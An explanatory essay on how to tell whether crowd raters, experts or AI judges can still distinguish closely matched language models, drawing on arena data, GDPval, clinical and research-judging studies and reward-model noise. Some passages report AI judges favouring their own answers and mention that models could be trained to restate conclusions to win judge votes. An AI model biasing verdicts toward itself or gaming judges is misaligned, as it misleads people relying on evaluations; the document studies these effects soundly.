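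In a 2024 paper, Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, had experts judge a sample of contests between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Crowd votes matched an expert's choice 72 to 83% of the time, nearly as often as two experts matched each other (79 to 90%).

The experts were graduate students who checked the answers' facts online, so the study mostly compared casual readers with careful ones. The models were also far apart in quality. Like the early translation studies, the study is good evidence that a crowd can judge large differences, but it provides little evidence about models 24 points apart.

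In November 2025 LMArena introduced Arena Expert, a separate ranking for difficult prompts of the kind specialists write. *Studying the Frontier*, also from LMArena, compares it with the main ranking using data from 1 December 2025, with style control.

| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

Grok was ahead by 5 points on general prompts, but Claude was ahead by 105 on expert ones. Claude's expected share of the votes rises from just over 49% on general prompts to about 65% on expert ones. Detecting the 5-point gap would take roughly 51,000 decisive votes, while about 120 would be enough to detect the 105-point gap.

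This example is extreme, since Claude Opus 4.5 gained more from the switch to expert prompts than any of the other 138 models in the analysis. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* gives a more general comparison. Expert prompts make up only about 5.5% of the total, and smaller samples produce more scattered scores, so LMArena drew equally small random samples of other votes. The top 30 models spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on "hard" prompts and 84 on expert prompts. The wider spread is therefore not just a result of having fewer votes.

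#### Prompts and raters change together

LMArena attributes the larger differences to the higher standards of experts. Its data can't establish this, because LMArena never verified that the voters were experts. Instead, an AI model, DeepSeek-V3, estimates whether each prompt shows expert-style reasoning. The person who wrote the prompt also votes on the answers, so the larger differences could come from harder prompts, different voters, or both.

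The prompts alone might explain the result. If Claude is much better than another model at graduate-level mathematics but only as good at birthday poems, a crowd that judged both kinds of prompt equally well would still produce a bigger gap on the mathematics. In Thurstone's model, the difference in quality (Δ) could have grown, the noise in the judgments (σ) could have shrunk, or both. The expert prompts also include a larger share of mathematics and engineering.

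Scale AI found that extended thinking helps mainly on difficult prompts, which makes this explanation plausible. But the people who wrote those prompts may also have been better at judging the answers.

Separating the effect of the prompts from the effect of the raters would require both groups to judge answers to both kinds of prompt. Suppose verified experts give Claude 65% of decisive votes on the expert prompts. If crowd raters who read the same answers also give it 65%, the difference in prompts explains the gap. If they give it 51%, the difference in raters explains it. LMArena has released 5,000 expert conversations, so a researcher could have other people judge the answers, though crowd raters would need a clear account of what each user wanted.

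### Programmers and other users

Scale AI has better information about who its voters are. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took users' latest job titles from their CVs and analysed about 108,000 contests from May 2024 to November 2025. Adding professions to a model that already included style improved its fit by more than chance would explain, even after they controlled for the prompt's topic.

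The effect of profession is statistically clear but small on average. The likelihood ratio for the improvement in fit would be about 209 if profession made no difference. It was 393 before controlling for topic and 305 afterwards, so controlling for topic removed about half of the excess. By a rough calculation, the rest corresponds to a typical shift of about 1.5 percentage points in a model's share of votes, though the shift could be much larger for particular models.

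Gu and colleagues looked more closely at 32,535 contests about coding. Software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models much higher than other users did. Engineers may have noticed better code, or they may use the models for different work. They asked more about managing large computer systems, while other users asked more about AI models and spreadsheets. Each group judged answers to its own questions, so this study has the same problem as Arena Expert.

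The problem is probably worse in law and medicine. Scale AI classed 51% of legal professionals' prompts about law and 61% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine as highly difficult, and the gap between professionals and other users was larger in these fields than in programming. A ranking based on doctors' votes would therefore also be based on much harder questions.

### A test on emotional support

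*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support, avoids this problem by showing experts and crowd raters the same answers. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. It replied to each post three times: once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

Chi and colleagues distinguished three things a reply can do: soothe the person, offer another way of seeing the situation (reframing), or agree with the person's view of what happened and who was to blame (endorsing). Replies written as a friend endorsed more and reframed less than the standard replies, and replies written as a therapist did the reverse. Endorsing can be appropriate, but it may also strengthen a mistaken and upsetting interpretation.

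Two clinically trained raters coded 60 replies. The crowd raters were 94 American adults. Each saw one post with its three replies, so about three people rated each reply. The figures below are agreement statistics.

| Behaviour | Two experts | Two crowd raters | Crowd average and expert average | Corrected for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
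| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 1.19 |

The last column applies Spearman's correction to the study's figures, using the earlier formula for the reliability of an average. For soothing, that formula gives 0.889 for two experts and 0.526 for three crowd raters, so the corrected agreement is 0.53 / √(0.889 × 0.526), or 0.78. The correction is only approximate because the agreement statistics also count differences in strictness.

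Crowd and expert raters judged soothing and reframing similarly, and most of their apparent disagreement was noise. For endorsing, correcting for noise gives an impossible result. The crowd raters barely agreed with each other, and the 95% interval for their reliability includes zero, so their reliability is too uncertain to support the correction. The experts' agreement with each other was also modest, which makes endorsing the behaviour with the least reliable standard for comparison.

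In the study, the crowd's majority vote detected only 60% of the endorsements that both experts identified. That figure depends partly on how willing people were to say that a reply endorsed anything. The crowd reported no endorsement in 86% of the cases where the experts found none. Combining the two figures gives a d′ of about 1.3.

For soothing, the crowd detected 86% of cases but correctly ruled out only 59% of non-cases. For reframing, the figures were 67% and 80%. Both pairs give a d′ of about 1.3, as does endorsement, so the majority vote distinguished all three behaviours about equally well, but raters were more reluctant to report endorsement. The d′ for endorsement is imprecise because its 60% detection rate is based on 18 of 30 cases. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 42% to 75%, which alone would allow a d′ from 0.9 to 1.8.

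The crowd's overall ratings barely reflected the differences between the replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, average helpfulness was 2.73 for the standard replies, 2.87 for the friend replies and 2.78 for the therapist replies. The friend and therapist replies passed an equivalence test with a margin of half a point. Yet the raters noticed some difference in presentation. They correctly identified which kind of reply they were reading 48% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

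An arena based on such ratings would have ranked the friend and the therapist equally, even though they responded differently. This is weaker evidence of a rater limit than it appears, because the experts only coded how each responded and didn't rate how helpful or desirable the replies were. The experts might have preferred the therapist's replies, or also found the two equally helpful. The crowd raters were also reading about strangers' problems, so they had less reason to care whether a reply encouraged someone's mistaken view of a quarrel.

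## Testing whether experts have reached their limit too

When experts split evenly between two models, the cause is as uncertain as when non-experts split evenly, so an analyst has to test the experts too.

### How to test an expert panel

Measuring agreement between experts is the easiest check, but as with crowd raters, low agreement can come from different standards as well as from guessing. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to AI-written business proposals. After training on a few of an expert's scores, the model matched between 22% and 46% of the rest, depending on the expert. With another training method, adding the expert's written criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues conclude that disagreement can reflect real differences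 in professional judgement, and that experts can't fully put their standards into words. However, a better model might have used the written criteria more effectively.

Control pairs for experts need errors that experts find hard to catch. A doctor who catches a tenfold overdose may still miss a dosing interval that went out of date last year. But if the analyst uses only errors that other experts found in ordinary reading, the test leaves out the errors that experts overlook, and the panel will look better than it is. Errors found in other ways, such as through a recalculation or a failed experiment, make a better test.

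An analyst can check experts' choices against later outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's judgement. For example, programmers could read two programs and say which is more likely to work, and the analyst could then run both on hidden tests. Only pairs in which one program passes and the other fails show whether the programmers chose correctly. The analyst should ask which program is more likely to work rather than which is better, because a program that passes every test can still be unreadable.

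Forecasts are much noisier. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two models put the chance at 70% and 60%. The first forecast is better, but the second will score better if the event doesn't happen. Even an expert who always recognises the better forecast will match the outcome only 70% of the time. If p is the expert's accuracy and c is how often the outcome favours the better answer, then

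share of verdicts that match the outcome = ½ + ½(2p − 1)(2c − 1).

An expert who picks the better forecast 60% of the time would match 54% of these outcomes. Distinguishing that from chance takes about 1,640 resolved forecasts, compared with 263 if the outcome always favoured the better forecast.

### Professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model produced three outputs per task and three experts graded each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

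The blinding wasn't perfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

Because the measure counts ties as successes, graders who stop seeing differences can raise a weaker model's score. If they call a share T of the comparisons ties and guess on the rest, the model scores 50% + T/2, or 60% with 20% ties. Guessing could produce 70.9% only if graders called 42% of comparisons ties, and 83% only if they called 66% ties. So unless ties were that common, the graders preferred the models' work in many cases.

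This also makes the newest models harder to rank. If two models both beat the professional's work most of the time, comparing each with that work becomes less and less useful for telling which is better. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest then replacing the human work with a strong model's output. Experts would have to judge two pieces of AI work against each other, which may be harder.

The graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, with half credit when one called a tie and the other didn't. Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak outputs are easier to distinguish from human work and that graders choose them less often. The second reason would raise agreement even if graders had no skill. For example, two graders who each independently picked the human work at random 80% of the time would agree in 68% of comparisons. The 70.8% figure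 therefore overstates how well graders could judge individual outputs, and a chance-corrected figure for the strongest model would be more useful.

Still, the graders had to justify their choices, and the specific faults they cited suggest that they weren't guessing. They marked Claude, Grok and Gemini down most often for not following instructions, and GPT-5 for formatting errors.

People can also find fault with much newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from work at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. But someone who finds two pieces of work below standard may not be able to say which is better.

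### Doctors and medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, included an indirect test of whether physicians could still see room for improvement in models' answers. Arora, Wei and colleagues gave physicians models' answers to health questions and asked them to write better ones. An AI grader then scored both versions against criteria that physicians had written. The physicians' versions scored higher than the answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models, but not higher than those from its April 2025 models.

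This is suggestive, but doctors who can no longer write a better answer could still be able to choose the better of two. The criteria may also have favoured long, thorough answers, which models write more readily than busy doctors do.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 practising US physicians directly compare answers to 620 questions that other doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each physician judged answers to questions from their own specialty without knowing which system had written each answer.

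On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, so OpenEvidence won 75% of the comparisons in which they had a preference. They were almost evenly divided between Gemini and Claude, preferring Gemini in 28.5% of comparisons and Claude in 26.4%, and calling the other 45% about equal.

The clear result for OpenEvidence works a little like a control pair, because it shows that these specialists could tell some good medical answers from others. The even split between Gemini and Claude therefore can't be due to a complete inability to judge, but the two models could still differ by less than the specialists could detect.

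Answer length may have influenced the specialists' judgments of accuracy. When its answer was shorter, each of the three general-purpose models lost on accuracy more often than it won, by over 20 percentage points. When its answer was longer, it won slightly more often than it lost, but the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, which may explain part of its poor result. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because OpenEvidence also came out ahead when its answer was shorter.

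#### How much the specialists agreed

Feng and colleagues report that physicians agreed in 74% to 77% of cases. They used a generous rule that counted two ratings as agreeing if the ratings were no more than one step apart on a five-point scale. Suppose physicians answer "about equal" 45% of the time, "somewhat better" 22.5% in each direction and "much better" 5% in each direction. Two physicians who picked answers at random in those proportions would agree 76% of the time under this rule.

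Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness and quality of sources, but only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. The specialists shared a standard, but their individual ratings were noisy. Haste may explain some of the noise, since half of the ratings took 127 seconds or less, and each covered two answers and five questions. GDPval's graders took over an hour, so the two studies could easily lead to different conclusions about what experts can detect.

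#### Two panels with opposite results

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the study's authors works for it and the statistician didn't know which system was which. It emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed it. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 34 percentage points among physicians who had an account with it and by 23 points among those who didn't. On questions from HealthBench, its overall margin fell from 25 points to 14.

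Another study, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, found that general-purpose models did better than specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues point out that its 12 graders came from one institution and scored answers one at a time against a rubric, and that its questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT service. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Both panels could still tell the systems apart to some extent, but they disagreed about which kind of tool was better. An analyst therefore needs to know which questions an expert panel judged and how it judged them, as well as whether its members could tell the answers apart.

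### Judging research

Experts seem closer to their limit when they judge AI-written research. For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each expert compared one of ten pairs of research reports, which an automated system had produced after running experiments. Five experts judged each pair, and two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

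By the agreement formula, a rate of 58% allows an average accuracy of up to 70%. But with ten pairs and five votes on each, guessing would give 50% agreement with a standard error of about five points, so the 58% rate can't rule out guessing. An AI judge in the study, GPT-5.5, matched the individual experts' choices 68% of the time, which makes guessing less likely, because the judge could have matched random choices that often only by luck. The experts and the judge were probably responding to some of the same features, though these could have been length or polish.

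*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* found more agreement in a much larger study, in which three experts labeled each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports on subjects from law to the arts. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three made the same choice on 57.8% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. The reports in the smaller study may have been harder to judge because they proposed and tested new ideas about language models, while these answered ordinary research questions.

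*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any AI system trained to predict these choices, which is a common mistake. If the experts make independent errors and are each right about 83% of the time, they agree with each other about 71% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each expert about 83% of the time, because only the expert would make errors.

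#### TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored the proposals for each topic, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions, barely above guessing. It was 68% for revised preferences that a researcher reported holding with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

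This estimate compares one pair of researchers with a second pair who had a separate discussion, so the two pairs hadn't talked each other into the same answer. It combines scores from different people because often neither of the second pair had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs of proposals where at least one researcher in the second pair had scored both.

| Material | Agreement between experts | Highest average accuracy this allows |
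|---|---|---|
| Proposals before discussion (Baig and colleagues) | 53% | 62% |
| Reports on new ideas (Artiles and colleagues) | 58% | 70% |
| Proposals after discussion, strong confidence (Baig and colleagues) | 68% | 80% |
| Reports on general questions (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*) | 71% | 83% |
| The 92 selected pairs of proposals (Baig and colleagues) | 77% | 87% |

The last column assumes that experts make independent errors and that one answer is better by a standard they share.

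The increase from 53% to 77% has two causes. Discussion corrected some researchers' misreadings of a proposal, so part of the apparent limit was carelessness. But selecting confident verdicts and large score differences also removed the hard cases, so the 77% doesn't show how well researchers would do on two proposals of similar quality, which is the situation an analyst faces with two frontier models.

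Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones lead to better research, so some of the agreement could reflect a shared mistake.

### Replacing the experts with AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than experts and never get tired. Companies increasingly use them by default to evaluate AI systems, often in panels of several models (Ding, 2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*). In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives new models automatic scores while human votes accumulate (Arena, 2026). If AI judges were also more accurate than experts, they could take over where experts reach their limit.

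In the study by Artiles and colleagues, GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. If all errors are independent, this means GPT-5.5 was the better judge, and the formula for two groups puts its accuracy at 95%. But ten pairs of reports are far too few to show whether it was. The 95% interval for its agreement with the experts runs from 54% to 80%, which implies an accuracy anywhere from 60% to an impossible 125%.

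On GDPval, an AI grader based on GPT-5 agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The grader did worst on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a cheaper judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%) on GDPval tasks, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 84%.

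TASTE gives less reason for optimism. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and almost all the others were within two standard errors of guessing. In a rerun that Sarah Wang described in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, only a score below about 40% is significantly worse than guessing, so a score slightly under 50% could be due to chance. Even so, models that are much better than their predecessors at other work seem to be no better at matching the researchers' preferences.

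#### The mismatch with clinical specialists

Feng and colleagues gave three AI judges the same pairs of medical answers as the physicians. The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. The comparison below uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

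| Judge | Average tau with the physicians' rankings |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 |
| All three judges together | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 |

The panel of three judges did worse than two of its members, so adding judges didn't help. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical usefulness, but the physicians ranked it last on all five questions.

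These correlations are rough. Four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by a third of a point. The physicians put Claude and Gemini within a percentage point of each other on accuracy, and a judge that reversed those two would lose a third of a point even though their order is essentially random. Feng and colleagues also ran the judges with minimal reasoning, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

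#### Judges that prefer their own answers

In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose those responses. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of contests, the same model as judge would choose them in 68%.

The gap doesn't prove bias, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers and the human voters may have missed their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies couldn't resolve this because they relied mainly on subjective tasks. The paper uses questions with a correct answer, so an analyst can see whether a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong. Such a choice isn't always favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may choose the same wrong answer no matter who wrote it. The analyst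 should therefore check how often the judge also accepts other models' errors.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of equally good answers and measured how often each of 20 models chose its own, compared with a baseline from pairs that didn't include its answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

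Their definition of "equally good" also depends on AI judges. Two other models scored every answer out of ten, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The two models' scores correlated at only 0.66. Human experts who sorted a difficult sample of answers by quality agreed with the automatic classification 79.8% of the time. Some of the measured self-preference could therefore reflect real differences that the scores missed.

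#### The echo effect

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether AI judges can rank models by accuracy without seeing the right answers. They used questions with known answers from five benchmarks. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, chose between pairs of answers, and they fitted Bradley–Terry scores to its choices. On four benchmarks, the resulting rankings had correlations above 0.9 with the true accuracy rankings. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, one in five pairs of models was in the wrong order, about half as many as when the judge marked each answer right or wrong.

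In almost 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge couldn't choose between them on correctness. The more accurate model still tended to win. Remeli and Hardt traced part of the judge's preference to echo, their term for text that repeats an answer the model has already given. If more accurate models repeat themselves more, echo would help produce a correct ranking for the wrong reason. A developer could exploit this by training a model to restate its conclusions, just as longer answers can win human votes.

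The rankings are weaker evidence about frontier models that are close in accuracy. Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose accuracies differed by at least one percentage point and ranked between 10 and 27 of them, many far apart. Over such a range, the correlation could still be above 0.9 if the top few models were in the wrong order.

#### How many human labels a judge can save

An analyst might accept that AI judges are biased and use a few human labels to correct them. The judge assesses every answer, people check a random sample, and the analyst uses the sample to estimate and remove the judge's average error. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, and the judge's verdicts cost nothing, the number of human labels needed falls from n to

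(1 − ρ²) × n.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can save more than half of the labels. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A judge that is right 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are false. Then ρ² is 0.44, and a study that needed 1,000 human labels still needs 556. As both the model and the judge become more accurate, the saving in this best case approaches one half but never reaches it. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

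This restriction is serious because the newest model is often better than any available judge. Saving half the cost is useful, but evaluation still requires people who can recognise the right answer. If those people have reached their limit, their labels can't correct the judge.

#### Where AI judges can check better than people

The theorem no longer applies if the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates, and checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A judge that searches for each claim, as in Arena's factuality audit, doesn't need the facts in advance. It can also check every claim in a long answer, which few human raters would do. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, most of the AI judges' apparent false alarms that reviewers checked were real errors.

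In Arena's "Interaction-as-a-Judge", an AI agent judges an application by using it. Arena reported in November 2026 that this improved both the evaluation of applications and the models that create them. In the study by Findeis and colleagues, AI judges that only read the programs chose the correct one less than half the time. Using an application lets a judge discover that a button does nothing, which it would otherwise have to infer from the code.

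The case for AI judges is therefore strongest for questions that a search, a calculation or a test can settle. Even there, most studies compare judges with an answer key, and few compare them directly with experts who have the same tools and enough time. On research proposals, where nobody can look up the answer, the best models agree with researchers much less often than researchers agree with each other. Medical advice falls between the two, because a judge can look up a drug's dose but not whether a particular patient should take it.

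## Reaching a verdict and choosing a remedy

An analyst usually needs several tests to explain an even vote, because most single results fit more than one explanation. In the table below, a result marked "decisive" is enough to establish an explanation, although other explanations may also hold. Unmarked results are only suggestive.

| Explanation | Vote count | Ties | Agreement | Surface features | Control pairs | Experts on the same answers |
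|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few votes | Interval includes margins that matter (decisive) | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Models equal | Passes an equivalence test | As common as on placebo pairs | High or low | No prediction | Raters catch small errors | Also level |
| Prompts hide the difference | Same raters favour one model on harder prompts (decisive) | Many "both are good" votes on easy prompts | Low on easy prompts | Strong where the content is equally good | Raters catch small errors | Level here, apart on harder prompts |
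| Rater limit | Level, even on hard prompts | May rise or fall | Near 50%, or higher through a shared bias | Strong, while accuracy has little weight | Near chance on small errors | Favour one model |
| Other values or divided tastes | Level overall, apart within groups | May rise or fall | Much higher with oneself than between raters (decisive for divided tastes) | Strong, with advantages that cancel | Raters catch small errors | May favour one model |

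Nothing in the table proves that two models are equal, and no single result establishes that raters have reached their limit. Raters who fail the control pairs may be missing errors that both models make equally often, and experts who favour one model may value different things from the crowd. Together, the two results are convincing evidence that raters have reached their limit, especially if the experts' reasons concern the kind of error that the crowd missed.

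### A worked diagnosis

In this invented case, a company has to choose between models A and B to answer small businesses' tax questions. It decides in advance that a preference margin below 0.02 wouldn't matter.

The company collects one vote from each of 8,000 people. Of these votes, 2,400 are ties, and A wins 2,828 of the other 5,600, or 50.5%. The 90% interval runs from 49.4% to 51.6%, which is within the chosen margin of an even split. More votes might reveal a lead, but it would be too small to matter to the company.

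Ties make up 32% of votes on the easiest third of the prompts and 28% on the hardest third, and A's share is close to one half on both. If the models seemed equal only because many prompts were too easy, one model should have done better on the hard ones. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the crowd might be unable to see the difference on hard prompts.

Five crowd raters judge each of the 500 pairs of answers in the overlap sample, with no ties allowed. Two raters agree 61% of the time, and raters who see a pair again a week later repeat their choice 62% of the time. Divided tastes don't explain the low agreement, because raters with stable but different tastes would repeat their own choices more often than they agreed with each other. The raters aren't guessing either, since guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

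The longer answer wins 73% of these votes, and each model writes the longer answer in half of the pairs. Raters who picked the longer answer 73% of the time and ignored everything else would agree with each other 61% of the time, so length alone could account for all of the agreement.

The two answers in each of the 400 control pairs are matched for length. In 300 pairs, one answer has a subtle error that accountants found in the models' own work, and in the other 100 the error is absurd. With five votes per pair, raters choose correctly 91% of the time on the absurd errors and 51% on the subtle ones. Allowing for the correlation between votes on the same pair, the 90% interval for the subtle errors is 48% to 54%. These results show that the raters are paying attention but can't spot the subtle errors.

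Finally, two accountants judge each of the 500 pairs in the overlap sample. They prefer A in 59.5% of their 1,000 verdicts, compared with 51% for the crowd on the same answers. The 8.5-point gap is 3.7 standard errors. The accountants agree with each other 70% of the time, pick the longer answer only 52% of the time and usually cite tax errors as their reason. A crowd rater agrees with an accountant 53% of the time, which puts the crowd's accuracy at about 55%, with an interval of roughly 51% to 58%.

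A is better at tax questions, and the crowd can practically no longer tell models apart on them. The company should choose A and stop using crowd votes to compare models on this subject.

If the crowd had scored 80% on the subtle errors and every other result had stayed the same, the diagnosis would be different values rather than inability. The raters would have shown that they can see the errors when the answers are equally long, so in ordinary pairs they must be giving more weight to length or to something that goes with it. The company could then keep its crowd and ask a separate question about accuracy, which is much cheaper than hiring accountants.

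If the experts had favored A in 50.5% of their verdicts and nothing else had changed, the crowd would still have failed the control pairs, but there would be no evidence that the models differ. The company couldn't declare them equal either, because a thousand expert verdicts are too few to establish equivalence within 0.02 and nobody has yet tested the accountants on control pairs.

### The price of weaker votes

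Raters near their limit still provide some information, so an analyst can try to compensate by collecting more votes. If raters are right with probability p, the preference margin is proportional to 2p − 1, and the information in each vote is proportional to (2p − 1)². That factor is 0.01 for raters who are right 55% of the time and 0.25 for those who are right 75% of the time, so the weaker raters have to cast 25 times as many votes to provide the same information.

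Lee measures the information in a vote by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a coin toss, a standard measure of how easily data can separate two hypotheses. Lee proves that this divergence is between 2δ² and 2.25δ² for margins δ up to a quarter. The exact formula gives a ratio of 26 instead of 25, so the simple rule is accurate enough for planning.

The next table applies the rule to the tax example. The accountants' verdicts imply that A gives the better answer on about 65% of prompts and B on 35%, so δ is 0.15 × (2p − 1).

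| Accuracy of a rater | Information per vote, (2p − 1)² | Expected share for A | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01 | 51.5% | 11,689 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 53.0% | 2,922 |
| 65% | 0.09 | 54.5% | 1,299 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 57.5% | 468 |
| 82% | 0.41 | 59.6% | 285 |

The accountants are right about 82% of the time, so one of their votes is worth about 41 crowd votes. Hiring them saves money if they cost less than about 41 times as much per vote.

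More votes help only if the crowd's mistakes don't favour one of the models. If B, the worse model, wrote the longer answer in 60% of pairs instead of half, the crowd's preference for longer answers would give B about 53% of the votes. Collecting more votes would then make the company more confident that B is better.

### What weak labels do to a reward model

The same rule applies when developers train on the votes. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, their corrected version of DPO has an error of order

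(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of labels and d is the number of parameters. To keep this bound constant, n has to grow with 1/(1 − 2ε)². Since ε is 1 − p, this is the same 25-fold cost. But the proof assumes that the errors are random and that the developer knows how common they are. Raters near their limit make more mistakes on some answers than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip*, a study from 2025, simulated errors that depend on the answers, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that ordinary training methods lost accuracy quickly as the share of wrong labels rose.

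The damage can be hard to see in a reward model's accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, after swapping between 0 and 50% of the labels. With 10% swapped, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy at picking the preferred answer. The gap between its scores for the two answers shrank much faster and had halved with 16% of labels swapped, compared with 33% for the larger model.

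Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Swapping half of the labels turned them into pure noise, and the reward model trained on them chose answers that were no better than random ones. Yet the scores it gave its chosen answers kept rising as it had more to choose from. It also tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.39 between score and length, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels.

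Errors on close pairs did the most damage. Swapping the 30% of labels on which the reward model was least certain nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% on which it was most certain left the signal largely intact. Raters near their limit also fail on close pairs, but the effect should be milder because raters who guess get half of the labels right, whereas Wu made all of those labels wrong.

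*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to contradict Wu, because with 25% random labels, a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test for such models, fell only from 0.843 to 0.804. But about half of random labels in a two-way choice are right by luck, so this level of noise corresponds to raters who are right 87.5% of the time. Raters who are right 55% of the time correspond to 90% random labels. With entirely random labels, the score was 0.532, close to guessing. RewardBench also measures accuracy, which was the least sensitive measure in Wu's experiments.

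Real datasets may already contain many errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, and the 50 people in Wu's study agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. Some of that disagreement is probably a matter of taste. Even so, Wu's "clean" reward model, which served as the standard for the others, was itself trained on many noisy labels.

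A developer who tests a reward model on held-out votes from the same crowd can't tell how good the model is. If the crowd is right 55% of the time, even a perfect reward model will match only 55% of the crowd's votes. The test set needs labels from control pairs or experts.

### Choosing a remedy

If there are too few votes, the company can collect more or report that the comparison is inconclusive. If the models are equal, it can choose by price or speed. If tastes are divided, it can report results for each group of users. If raters value something other than accuracy, it can ask about accuracy separately. The other two explanations take more work to address.

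#### Harder prompts

Harder or curated prompts can reveal a difference that easy prompts hide. Lee found only modest gains from curated prompts but advises considering them when a pilot shows a margin below about 0.05. LMArena's expert prompts separated Claude Opus 4.5 from Grok 4.1 far more clearly than general prompts did.

Harder prompts can also change the ranking. LMArena compared each model's score on expert prompts with its score on general ones. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points, and other models lost 9. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without extended reasoning and 52 with it, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the gains. A company should therefore take its hard prompts from the work it needs done.

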